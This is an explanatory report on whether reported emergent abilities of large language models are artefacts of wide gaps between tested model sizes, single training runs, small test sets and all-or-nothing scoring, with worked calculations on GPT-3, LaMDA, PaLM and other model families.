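# Do sudden jumps in AI capability come from testing too few models? Model size gaps, single training runs and the cost of more

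## What is an emergent ability, and how many models stood behind the claims?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Training starts with random parameter values and adjusts them slightly to reduce the error between the model's prediction and the actual next token, repeating this over billions of tokens.

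Developers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3.

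The average error in predicting the next token is the pretraining loss. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) × the sum over all tokens of ln p(token given the tokens before it).

A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, while one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39.

Two training runs with the same model size, data and settings can still produce different models if their random seeds differ. The random seed is a number that determines the starting values of the parameters and, usually, the order of the training data. Runs that differ only in their seed are called repeated runs, and the spread of their scores is called run-to-run variation. During a run, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which they can test later to see how a skill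 developed.

To measure how model size affects a skill, researchers train a family of models in several sizes (a size grid), give them all the same test and plot score against size or training compute. The resulting plot is called a scaling curve. Its horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, so every tenfold increase covers the same distance, whether from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters or from 10 billion to 100 billion. Each model is one point on the plot, and the line between two points is a guess about sizes that nobody trained.

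Brown's team plotted pretraining loss for eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. Loss fell with compute along a power law (a straight line when both axes are logarithmic), with at most a slight departure at the largest scale. Many task scores also rose smoothly, but arithmetic scores did not. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. This report calls a large rise between two neighbouring tested models a jump, whatever its cause.

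### The definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definition, which is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Wei and colleagues add that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They expect scores on a scaling curve to stay near chance up to some critical scale and to be well above chance beyond it.

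The definition contains two claims, and either can be true without the other. Sharpness means that the score stays flat and then climbs steeply. Unpredictability means that the flat part gave an observer no warning of the climb. A slow climb can surprise an observer if it begins beyond the largest model tested so far, and a steep one can be foreseeable if some other measurement tracks it. The definition gives no numbers for how steep a rise must be, how close to chance counts as "near", or how far apart in size the smaller and larger models may be.

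Wei and colleagues considered "near-random performance" a potentially subjective notion when they classified 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of language-model tests. Two of them therefore sorted the tasks by hand and kept the "emergent" label only where both agreed. They classed 67 tasks, about a third, as emergent. Nearly as many, 58, improved smoothly, and on 45 no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these descriptions, some because they had too few test questions.

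An obvious objection is that a curve plotted from only a few models will look jagged whatever the underlying trend. Wei, the survey's lead author, addresses this in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He concedes that it is hard to believe a model with 1,000,000 parameters would guess at random while one with 1,000,001 gets 90% right, and that the rise might well turn out smooth if the model sizes were spaced closely enough. He replies that such closely spaced sets of models do not exist in practice, and that the flat stretch would still have given no hint of the rise. He adds that some behaviours, such as the loss of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some evaluations, can be predicted from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, while others cannot be predicted even from models with half the compute.

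With that reply, the case for emergence depends on unpredictability and much less on sharpness. This is a fair position, but it changes the meaning of "emergent". If performance rises smoothly across closely spaced model sizes, then someone testing those sizes would have seen the rise begin, and the surprise came partly from the choice of sizes.

Wei also defends the logarithmic axis because developers scale models by multiplying their size. In Google's PaLM and LaMDA families, each model is larger than the last by a factor of about eight and two, respectively. When he redrew one of the arithmetic plots on a linear axis, the rise between GPT-3's models of roughly 7 billion and 13 billion parameters was still visible. The kind of axis is therefore a poor explanation for jumps. The number and position of the models on the plot could still explain them, and both can be measured.

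### The size grids

The table gives the grids of the five families that supplied most of the early evidence. The GPT-3 sizes come from Brown and colleagues. The other sizes and all the compute figures come from the appendix in which Wei and colleagues describe the models they analysed. A gap is the ratio between two neighbouring sizes.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Gaps, smallest to largest | Last gap in training compute | Models per size |
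|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 125M, 350M, 760M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B, 175B | 2.8, 2.2, 1.7, 2.1, 2.5, 1.9, 13 | 14-fold | 1 |
| LaMDA (Google) | 2.1M, 17M, 57M, 134M, 262M, 453M, 1.1B, 2.1B, 3.6B, 8.6B, 29B, 69B, 137B | 8.1, 3.4, 2.4, 2.0, 1.7, 2.4, 1.9, 1.7, 2.4, 3.4, 2.4, 2.0 | 4.6-fold | 1 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 417M, 1.4B, 7.1B, 280B | 3.4, 5.1, 39 | 43-fold | 1 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 417M, 1.4B, 7.1B, 70B | 3.4, 5.1, 9.9 | 66-fold | 1 |
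| PaLM (Google) | 8B, 62B, 540B | 7.8, 8.7 | 8.7-fold | 1 |

In four of the five families, the last gap in model size is the widest, because developers trained the small models as pilots and the big one as the product. Wei and colleagues list nine abilities that appear when a model sees a few worked examples in its prompt, and give the scale at which each emerged. Seven of the nine emerged at the largest model of the family. They include four- and five-digit arithmetic at GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, truthful answers to trick questions at Gopher's 280 billion, and three entries for MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, one each for GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla. In all seven cases, the score rose somewhere inside the family's widest gap, and there was no larger model in the family to show whether it had levelled off or was still climbing.

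The largest Chinchilla model has ten times the parameters of the next one down. It also trained on 1.34 trillion tokens rather than 199 billion, so it used 66 times as much compute. The gap between these two neighbouring points on an MMLU plot is therefore wider when the horizontal axis shows compute rather than parameters.

The other two of the nine abilities are three-digit addition and subtraction, which the catalogue lists as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, and the detection of toxic comments, listed for Gopher at 7.1 billion. The arithmetic case is better evidence for a real threshold because the next smaller model has 6.7 billion parameters, a gap of less than twofold. However, the catalogue records the first size at which the score rises above its baseline. On GPT-3's original arithmetic tests, the 13-billion model still scored below 10% on three-digit sums, and most of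 the rise to 80% occurred across the 13-fold gap between it and the next larger model.

LaMDA is the strongest case for emergence. Its thirteen sizes are the most closely spaced of the five families, with no gap wider than 3.4-fold above 17 million parameters. Wei and colleagues still found that its arithmetic score stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute before rising at the 69-billion model, and a missing middle size cannot easily explain that. However, the steps up to the two largest models are bigger than the parameter counts suggest, because those models also had more training data. The 29-billion model trained on 132 billion tokens, the 69-billion model on 292 billion and the 137-billion model on 674 billion, so compute grew fivefold on the step where the score rose. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the family, compares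 only three sizes, of 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters, which leaves a 17-fold gap at the top.

The last column of the table shows one model at each size in every row, so each score comes from a single random seed. The reason is cost. Thoppilan and colleagues needed 1,024 specialised chips for about 58 days to train their largest model. When Brown and colleagues found that a programming error had left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, they judged it too expensive to train the model again. A team that cannot afford a second run to fix a known error is unlikely to pay for one to measure how much scores vary with the seed. Outsiders who wanted to check the claims had even fewer sizes to test. In March 2023 they could query four of GPT-3's eight.

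### Verdicts from three sizes

PaLM had the coarsest grid of model sizes and accounted for the largest share of the claims. Its developers judged some of the improvements "discontinuous" from three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters). With three points, the test is how far the largest model's score lies above a straight line through the scores of the two smaller ones. The sizes are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, so the line rises only about 6% more over the second gap than over the first. If a task's score went from 25% to 27% between 8 and 62 billion parameters, the line would put the 540-billion model at about 29%, and a real score of 50% would look discontinuous.

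A break would produce that result, but so would any smooth curve that is still bending upward at 62 billion parameters. Three points are too few to distinguish a break from a smooth curve, because two are needed to draw the line and only one is left to test it. An unlucky random seed for the 62-billion-parameter model would also lower the line and enlarge the apparent break.

Many claims depend on this grid. Of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues labelled emergent, 25 had already risen above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA. The other 42, a fifth of all the tasks they sorted, did so only with PaLM. They list 14 on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance although the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, which seems to leave 28 that rest on the 540-billion-parameter model alone. So does one of their showcase examples, the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the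 same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 stayed at chance on it at every size, and Brown's team suspected that its architecture was the cause. PaLM, with broadly the same architecture, then rose above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the flat curve misled experts, and so that the ability was unpredictable, but weak evidence that the rise was sharp, since it could have been spread over a ninefold range of sizes.

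Some researchers still draw conclusions about scaling from a few model sizes. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored 49 chat models on emotional support, using other language models as judges. They had predicted that one skill, matching the user's emotional tone, would improve gradually with size along a power law. They declared this prediction "definitively falsified" in four model families. For one of these, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, they fitted curves to three sizes (4, 9 and 27 billion parameters).

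The first of their two pieces of evidence is a measure of overlap called Cliff's delta. It is the chance that a randomly chosen score from the larger model is higher than one from the smaller model, minus the chance that it is lower. Between neighbouring Qwen3.5 models it reached 0.911, where 1 would mean that the larger model always scores higher. This shows convincingly that the two models differ, but not how scores change at the sizes in between. A steady rise across a wide enough gap would give the same value.

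The other evidence is the fit of a power law to the three model sizes. On most of the nine skills, the line accounted for 76% to 86% of the variation, and Huang and colleagues took the unexplained remainder as a sign of jumps. Three points do not support that inference. Suppose that, on the logarithmic scale of the fit, four fifths of the total rise came between 4 and 9 billion parameters and one fifth between 9 and 27 billion. The line would then account for 83% of the variation, but a smooth curve that flattens as scores near the top of a ten-point scale could easily rise in those proportions.

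The same appendix acknowledges that a stable fit needs at least five model sizes, because a curve with a break in it has five to seven adjustable quantities. The team planned to add intermediate sizes, such as 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. Their standard for strong emergence required a successful fit of this kind and two other tests. They also found that smaller Qwen3.5 models leaked their private reasoning into replies more often, at rates of 72%, 43% and 28% from the smallest to the largest of the three, so part of the rise in scores may reflect cleaner replies.

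A second result from 2026 concerns the same model family and is harder to explain by a wide gap between sizes. On *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scores 0% and the 9-billion one scores 56.6%, a steep rise for little more than a doubling in size. The score then climbs only to 70.7% at 397 billion parameters. These models had been trained further to follow instructions after pretraining. The 9-billion model with pretraining alone scores at the floor, as do pretrained models of the older Qwen2.5 family from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. *ContractBench* therefore attributes the jump to the Qwen3.5 training recipe. A jump between model sizes may come from a later stage of training that worked at one size and failed at another, and with one released model per size, nobody can tell whether it would fail there again.

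### Three readings of a jump

If two models next to each other in size are each trained once, and the smaller scores at the bottom of the scale while the larger scores near the top, there are at least three possible explanations.

In one case, scores rise gradually with model size in every run. Any model of intermediate size would have scored in between, and repeated runs at one size would agree closely. The jump appears because nobody trained models at the sizes where scores were rising. A scoring rule that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can make the rise steeper.

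Another possibility is that an ability appears at a fixed model size. Every training run below that size would fail and every run above it would succeed, whatever the seed. Testing more sizes would then locate the jump more precisely but would not smooth it out. The threshold could be fixed only within a single training recipe, since PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model managed tasks that larger models from other families failed.

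On the last reading, whether a run learns the task depends on chance. Some runs at a given size learn it and others do not, so scores fall into a low and a high group. The success rate, which is the share of runs in the high group, changes with size. It can grow slowly even though each run still looks like a clear failure or a clear success. Suppose the success rate is 30% at the smaller size and 70% at the larger. A team that trains one model at each size then has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, and may report a threshold between the two sizes. There is a 21% chance that both models fail, a 21% chance that both succeed, and a 9% chance that the smaller model succeeds while the larger one fails.

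## How does a gap between model sizes make a smooth rise look like a jump?

A gradual rise in score can look like a jump if it happens across untested model sizes. How much of the rise can fall within a single gap depends on the size of the gap and on the transition width. The transition width is the factor by which a model must grow for its score to go from 10% to 90% of the full rise.

### How much of a rise fits into one gap

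A test score has a floor (zero, or whatever a guesser would get) and a ceiling, so a smooth rise from one to the other starts flat, steepens and levels off again. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) derives this S-shape from the chance that the correct next token is among a model's k highest-ranked candidates. An answer of N tokens needs N such successes, so the chance of a complete answer is the single-token chance raised to the power N. If the negative logarithm of the single-token chance falls as a power law in model size, the negative logarithm for the whole answer is N times as large and falls in the same way. The chance of a complete answer then follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of model size.

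The logistic curve is the easiest S-shaped curve to work with. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of model size, so that one unit of x is a tenfold step. Let m be the value of x at the midpoint of the rise, and let s set the steepness, with a smaller s meaning a steeper curve. Then

share of the rise completed at x = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/s)).

This share is 10% where (x − m)/s = −ln 9 and 90% where (x − m)/s = ln 9. The two points are 2 × ln 9 × s, or about 4.39s, tenfold steps apart. If the rise from 10% to 90% takes one tenfold increase in size, s is therefore about 0.23.

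Now place two tested models d tenfold steps apart, at equal distances on either side of the midpoint. The part of the rise that falls between them is the curve's value at the larger model minus its value at the smaller one:

share inside the gap = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/(2s))) − 1 / (1 + e^(d/(2s))) = tanh(d/(4s)).

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is 0 when d is 0 and approaches 1 as d grows. The result depends only on the ratio of d to s. When the gap equals the transition width, the formula gives 80%, which matches the definition of the width.

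In March 2023, the GPT-3 models available to outsiders included none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. That is a 26-fold gap, so d = 1.42. If a gradual rise takes a tenfold increase in parameters and is centred on this gap, 91% of it (tanh(1.42/0.91)) falls within the gap and would appear as a single step on the plot. The next table repeats the calculation for other gaps and transition widths.

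| Gap | Rise takes threefold growth | Rise takes tenfold growth | Rise takes hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (typical of LaMDA) | 60% | 32% | 16% |
| 8.7-fold (PaLM, 62B to 540B) | 97% | 77% | 47% |
| 13-fold (GPT-3, 13B to 175B) | 99% | 85% | 55% |
| 26-fold (GPT-3, 6.7B to 175B) | over 99% | 91% | 65% |
| 39-fold (Gopher, 7.1B to 280B) | over 99% | 94% | 70% |

These are the largest shares possible, because a gap contains the most of a rise when the rise's midpoint is at the centre of the gap. If the midpoint coincides with a tested size, the gap contains less than half of the rise, and the model at that size scores halfway up, which reveals the gradual climb. But the midpoint does not have to be exactly central. With the 26-fold gap and a tenfold transition, any midpoint between about 21 billion and 55 billion parameters leaves the smaller model below 10% of the rise and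 the larger one above 90%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, list testing too few large models as one of three causes of apparent emergence. They also deliberately produced a jump in a family of small image classifiers that read handwritten digits. Accuracy on single digits rose with model size along an ordinary S-shaped curve. When they gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right, the rise looked like a published emergent ability, especially if they also plotted only a few sizes. The demonstration combined stricter scoring with fewer sizes, so it does not measure how much the gaps between sizes contributed.

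The closest thing to a direct check for language models is to test more of them on the same tasks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) pools public models from many families. With these additional data points, several tasks previously listed as emergent abilities follow smooth S-shaped curves. This is good evidence against a threshold shared by all families, but weaker evidence against a threshold within any single family, because pooling families with thresholds at different places could also produce a smooth curve.

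### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues used GPT-3's arithmetic as their first example of an abrupt gain and called the plot a "hockey stick". On three-digit addition with worked examples in the prompt, Brown and colleagues reported scores of 0.15% for the smallest model, only 0.9% at 6.7 billion parameters, 8.4% at 13 billion and about 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues place the transition somewhere between 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, depending on the operation and the number of digits, and the model sizes tested don't allow a much more precise estimate.

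Accuracy on addition is 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. A logistic curve from 0% to 100% that passes through both scores has its midpoint at 68 billion parameters and takes about a 20-fold increase in size to rise from 10% to 90%. That rise is spread over a wider range of sizes than the roughly 13-fold gap between the two models, even though it looks like a jump between them. A sudden step from 8% to 80% at any size between the two models fits the same scores equally well.

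The smooth curve and the step differ at sizes that OpenAI did not train. At 48 billion parameters, halfway across the gap on the logarithmic axis, the smooth curve predicts a score of about 37%. The step predicts roughly 8% if the threshold is above that size and roughly 80% if it is below. With 2,000 test questions, the sampling error on a score of 37% is about one percentage point, so a single model of that size would have been enough to distinguish the step from this particular curve, if its training run was typical.

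Any two-parameter curve can be made to pass through two points, so the fit alone is not evidence of smoothness. The next smaller model, with 6.7 billion parameters, provides a modest test. The logistic curve predicts that it would score 3.2%, or about 63 correct answers out of 2,000, but it got 18. The choice of questions can't explain a gap that large. The power-law form from *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, drawn through the same two upper points, predicts 0.9% at 6.7 billion, which is what Brown's team measured. It does worse at 2.7 billion, where it predicts almost 0% and the measured score was 0.75%. Neither curve is exactly right, but they give roughly the same score for the missing 48-billion-parameter model, which the power-law form puts at 47%.

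*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) provides some independent support for a gradual rise. It finds that the loss on correct answers to arithmetic problems falls smoothly as models grow. This loss reflects how much probability a model gives the correct answer, even when it picks another. Models were therefore already giving the right answers more probability while their scores looked flat. But a smooth trend across the tested sizes doesn't show what happens between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

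Ganguli and colleagues give another example with a much narrower gap. Google's program-writing models solved a given programming problem in 6% of their attempts at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude. These two models are only twofold apart, so a missing size between them is unlikely to explain the jump. The rise is also small. If the score eventually approaches 100%, a logistic curve through these two points has a transition width of about 40-fold, twice that of the addition curve. A lower ceiling would make the transition narrower. The doubling from 6% to 13% fits the lower end of a wide S-shaped curve, although it looks abrupt next to the flat stretch before it.

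### What it would mean for a jump to be real

No finite set of models can prove that a scaling curve is discontinuous, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points. Strict continuity doesn't even make sense here, since the number of parameters is a whole number. But the data can limit the transition width. If one model is less than 10% of the way up the rise and the next is more than 90%, the transition fits in the gap between their sizes. A 13-fold gap then shows that the transition takes at most a 13-fold increase in size, though the true figure could be 12-fold or 1.01-fold.

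GPT-3's three-digit addition scores do not provide even that limit, because 80% is less than 90% of the way to 100% and the true ceiling is unknown. A smooth curve that rises over a 20-fold range of model sizes could therefore fit a gap of only 13-fold between models.

A score from the middle of a rise sets a minimum width for that rise. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 8.9% on two-digit addition at 2.7 billion parameters, 11.9% at 6.7 billion, 55.5% at 13 billion and 100% at 175 billion. If the curve never falls and runs from 0% to 100%, it passes 10% somewhere between 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion, and 90% somewhere between 13 billion and 175 billion. The rise from 10% to 90% therefore spans at least a 1.9-fold and at most a 65-fold increase in model size. This rules out a single sharp step for the models actually trained, although the luck of one run could have produced the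 middle score. Two-digit addition looks more gradual than three-digit addition at least partly because one of the eight model sizes happened to fall in the middle of its rise.

For practical purposes, a jump is real if the transition spans a narrow range of model sizes, but what counts as narrow depends on how the result will be used. Someone studying how networks learn may want to know whether the range is twofold or 1.1-fold. A developer about to train a model ten times larger than the last one gets little warning from a transition that spans a tenfold range, even if it is smooth. Wei's point about the flat stretch applies to this developer, but not to one who doubles the size each time and tests every model.

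Any verdict on whether an ability is emergent depends on which model sizes were tested. Few claims of emergence come with this qualification, but *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) includes it. The paper uses regression to test whether performance improves in proportion to scale. It classifies an ability as emergent only for the sizes analysed, not for the whole model family, because new models could be smaller, larger or in between.

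In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that an abrupt scaling curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence as physicists use the word. Following the complexity scientists Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, they instead ask whether the network has developed a compact internal mechanism that explains the new behaviour, and whether interfering with that mechanism changes the behaviour. These are reasonable questions, but they are separate from whether the ability appeared suddenly. A mechanism could form gradually as models grow, and finding one in the largest model would not show how quickly the ability developed between two sizes.

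### A jump score that leaves out the sizes

Researchers have also tried to measure jumps with a formula instead of by eye. The developers of BIG-Bench proposed a measure that they called breakthroughness, and Schaeffer and colleagues used it under the name "emergence score" to screen the benchmark's tasks:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared differences between neighbouring scores).

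The sign is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 have differences of 5, 10 and 70. The squared differences are 25, 100 and 4,900. Their median is 100, and its square root is 10. Dividing the range of 85 by 10 gives an emergence score of 8.5.

This calculation uses model sizes only to put the scores in order, so the result is 8.5 whether the last model is twice or a thousand times as large as the one before it. The result does depend on the number of models. If thirteen models improve by the same amount at every step, the range is twelve times the median difference and the emergence score is 12, so this steady rise ranks above four models with a leap from 20 to 90.

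The sequence 5, 10, 20, 90 can come from a smooth curve. On one such logistic curve, a model with N billion parameters scores N²/(N² + 60²). The curve has its midpoint at 60 billion parameters and a ninefold transition width. Models of 14, 20, 30 and 180 billion parameters score almost exactly 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on it. The table shows how the emergence score changes when more sizes fill the gap. Its last row adds an imaginary 48-billion-parameter model to GPT-3's real addition scores.

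| Scores used | Largest rise between neighbours | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve at 14B, 20B, 30B, 180B | 70 points | 8.5 |
| The same, with 60B and 120B added | 30 points | 8.5 |
| Smooth curve at GPT-3's eight sizes | 85 points | about 580 |
| The same, with 30B, 60B and 120B added | 30 points | 37 |
| GPT-3's measured three-digit addition | 72 points | about 320 |
| The same, with a 48B model at 37% added | 43 points | about 290 |

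The first four rows describe the same smooth curve, but their emergence scores range from 8.5 to about 580. The score depends mostly on how many models are on the flat part of the curve, where neighbouring scores hardly differ and the median difference becomes tiny. For the real addition scores, the median difference is a quarter of a percentage point, or five questions out of 2,000. A model that filled the gap by scoring 37% would be strong evidence for a gradual rise, but it would lower the emergence score by only about a tenth.

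*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) presents breakthroughness alongside linearity, a companion measure from BIG-Bench that uses the mean of the squared differences instead of the median. The mean gives most weight to the largest rise, so linearity does change when a gap is filled. Its highest possible value is the number of gaps. For scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90, linearity is 2.1 out of a possible 3, and with the two extra models it is 4.2 out of 5. But linearity doesn't account for the distances between model sizes either.

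Schaeffer and colleagues accept that a high emergence score only suggests emergence, and they also checked their results against tasks that Wei had labelled by hand. Berti and colleagues are less cautious, describing tasks with high breakthroughness, such as identifying chemical elements, as ones on which performance jumped unpredictably at a certain scale. Breakthroughness cannot show this, because its formula does not include the distances between model sizes. A useful measure of sharpness would have to estimate the transition width, or at least report the gap between model sizes alongside the rise.

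### Grids that stop too early

A gap between model sizes exaggerates a rise that happens within the tested range. If much of the rise happens beyond the largest model, the tests understate it or miss it. The GPT-3 results are a mild case. Without worked examples in the prompt, the score on three-digit addition rises from 1.4% at 13 billion parameters to 34.2% at 175 billion. A logistic curve through these two points has its midpoint near 280 billion, well above the largest size tested. If the tests had stopped at 13 billion, readers could have confidently concluded that language models cannot add three-digit numbers without worked examples.

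The Inverse Scaling Prize provides a larger set of cases in which the trend itself was misleading. The competition offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers chose eleven tasks from more than eighty submissions, having tested them on model families that included Gopher, Chinchilla and a set of Anthropic models, the largest with 280 billion parameters. A reader of those curves could easily have concluded that even larger models would do worse still.

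Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same prompts on four PaLM models, of 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest had used about 4.5 times as much training compute as any model in the original test. With this model included, scores still fell with size on only four of the eleven tasks. On six, they fell and then rose again, and on one, Repetitive Algebra, they rose throughout.

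The team speculates that each of these problems contains an easier "distractor task". In one of them, Redefine, the model must treat an expression such as 998+109 as text and give its first digit. The right answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1,107 and answers 1. A small model can neither add nor follow the instruction, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can add but doesn't follow the instruction, so it is wrong more often than if it guessed. A large enough model can add but follows the instruction instead. The team did not test this explanation, and Redefine is one of the four tasks on which results kept getting worse.

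*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* describes a similar middle stage in GPT-3's answers about American presidents. The smallest models assigned almost no probability to the right answer. Larger ones favoured George Washington as both the first and second president, and only the largest distinguished between the two questions. If the tested sizes had stopped at the middle group, the results for the second question would have shown larger models assigning more probability to a wrong answer.

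The reversals do not prove that a larger Gopher would have turned upwards, because PaLM differs from the earlier families in its training data as well as its size. Each U-shaped curve has only four model sizes, and the largest is nearly nine times the size of the next, so nobody knows where in that gap a late recovery began or how steep it was. On several tasks where performance turned upwards, the 540-billion-parameter model still did no better than the 1-billion one, or remained close to chance. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made all four of the remaining downward curves U-shaped or flat.

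A study can also miss a rise if its smallest model is too large. Huang and colleagues found that larger Qwen3.5 models handled safety in emotional conversations almost no better than smaller ones. They suggest that training to refuse harmful requests had brought even the smallest model close to the maximum score. If so, the whole rise in that skill happens below 4 billion parameters, and a curve that starts there looks flat even though size matters in smaller models.

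## How much can the scoring rule, a small test set and chance add?

Schaeffer and colleagues name gaps between model sizes as one of three causes of apparent emergence. They put most weight on the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score, and some on test sets too small to capture weak models' rare successes. Both can make a curve look flat and then steep even when a developer trains every size. Variation between training runs can also create or enlarge a jump.

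### All-or-nothing scoring

If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting a whole answer of L tokens right is

accuracy = p^L.

Exact string match measures this chance, since it gives one point for a perfect answer and zero for any other. Token edit distance gives partial credit by counting how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the model's only errors are wrong tokens, the average distance is L × (1 − p). The table compares the two metrics for a five-token answer.

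| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Going from 50% to 70% per token removes one wrong token and adds 14 points of accuracy. Going from 70% to 90% removes one more and adds 42 points.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues use the power-law form from the previous section. If N is the number of parameters, and c and a are positive constants, then

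accuracy = e^(−L × (c/N)^a).

This formula sets a limit on what the scoring rule can explain. Accuracy rises from 10% to 90% when N grows by a factor of 21.9^(1/a), where 21.9 is ln 0.1 divided by ln 0.9. This factor does not depend on the answer length L, so a longer answer only moves the rise to models L^(1/a) times larger. With a = 1, both a one-token and a five-token answer need a 22-fold increase in size, but the five-token rise happens at models five times as large. The five-token rise looks more sudden because the tested sizes include the flat bottom of its curve, while the smallest tested model may already be halfway up the one-token curve.

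All-or-nothing scoring does make other smooth curves narrower. Suppose the chance of getting one digit right follows a logistic curve from 10%, a blind guess, to 100%, with a transition width of tenfold in model size. Accuracy on the whole five-digit answer then has a sixfold width, and the width stays above about fivefold however long the answer is. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore explain why small models seem to have no ability, but it is a poor explanation for a rise that takes only a doubling in size.

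Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false. When a model adds numbers, for example, one forgotten carry can spoil several digits. When errors cluster like this, more answers are perfect than p^L predicts, so the formula gives the approximate shape of the curve but not exact scores.

Multiple-choice tests usually give a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% goes from no credit to full credit. Its Brier score, the squared difference between the assigned probability and the true outcome, only improves from 0.26 to 0.24. However, a test score is an average over many questions, so it jumps only if models start getting many questions right at about the same model size. Otherwise, it rises gradually even under the usual rule.

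### Changing the metric on real models

Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on the four GPT-3 models they could query. The tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. They scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose steeply at the largest model, while scores under token edit distance improved much more steadily. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

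Berti and colleagues reply that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular and that the paper does not statistically test its claim that the formula matches the data. They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is only one edit from the correct answer but off by 7,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues use edit distance to find out whether the error per token falls smoothly, so the size of the numerical error in that example doesn't matter. The example would be decisive if they were using edit distance to grade arithmetic. A more serious problem is that partial credit can come from an easier skill. A model can get the last digit of a sum right by adding only the last digits of the two numbers, without learning to carry. Its edit distance would then improve steadily while it still couldn't add. Changing the metric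 also doesn't close the 26-fold gap below the largest model.

LaMDA allows a better test of the metric alone because it comes in thirteen closely spaced sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues took BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA seemed to show emergent abilities under the usual multiple-choice rule and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This is direct evidence that the scoring rule can create a jump in a real language model. However, Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, and note that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, showed no emergence under the original metric either.

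The paper's most quoted figure is that two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for over 92% of the hand-labelled emergent abilities in BIG-Bench. Only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics had any. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how common the two metrics are. If 90% of all tasks used them, they would account for about 90% of the emergent abilities even if they had caused none. The remaining 8% may not be real jumps either, since they could come from wide gaps between model sizes, small test sets, lucky runs or another metric that distorts the scores. Some of the 92% could also be real, because an ability with a real threshold would still produce a jump under exact match.

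Berti and colleagues point to four tasks in Wei's survey, including one on chemical elements and one on phonetic transliteration, where scores rose sharply even with partial credit. These cases weaken the argument that the metric causes the jumps, but they don't establish a threshold, because partial credit doesn't show how models between the tested sizes would score. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, because researchers have also seen continuous measures change sharply within single training runs.

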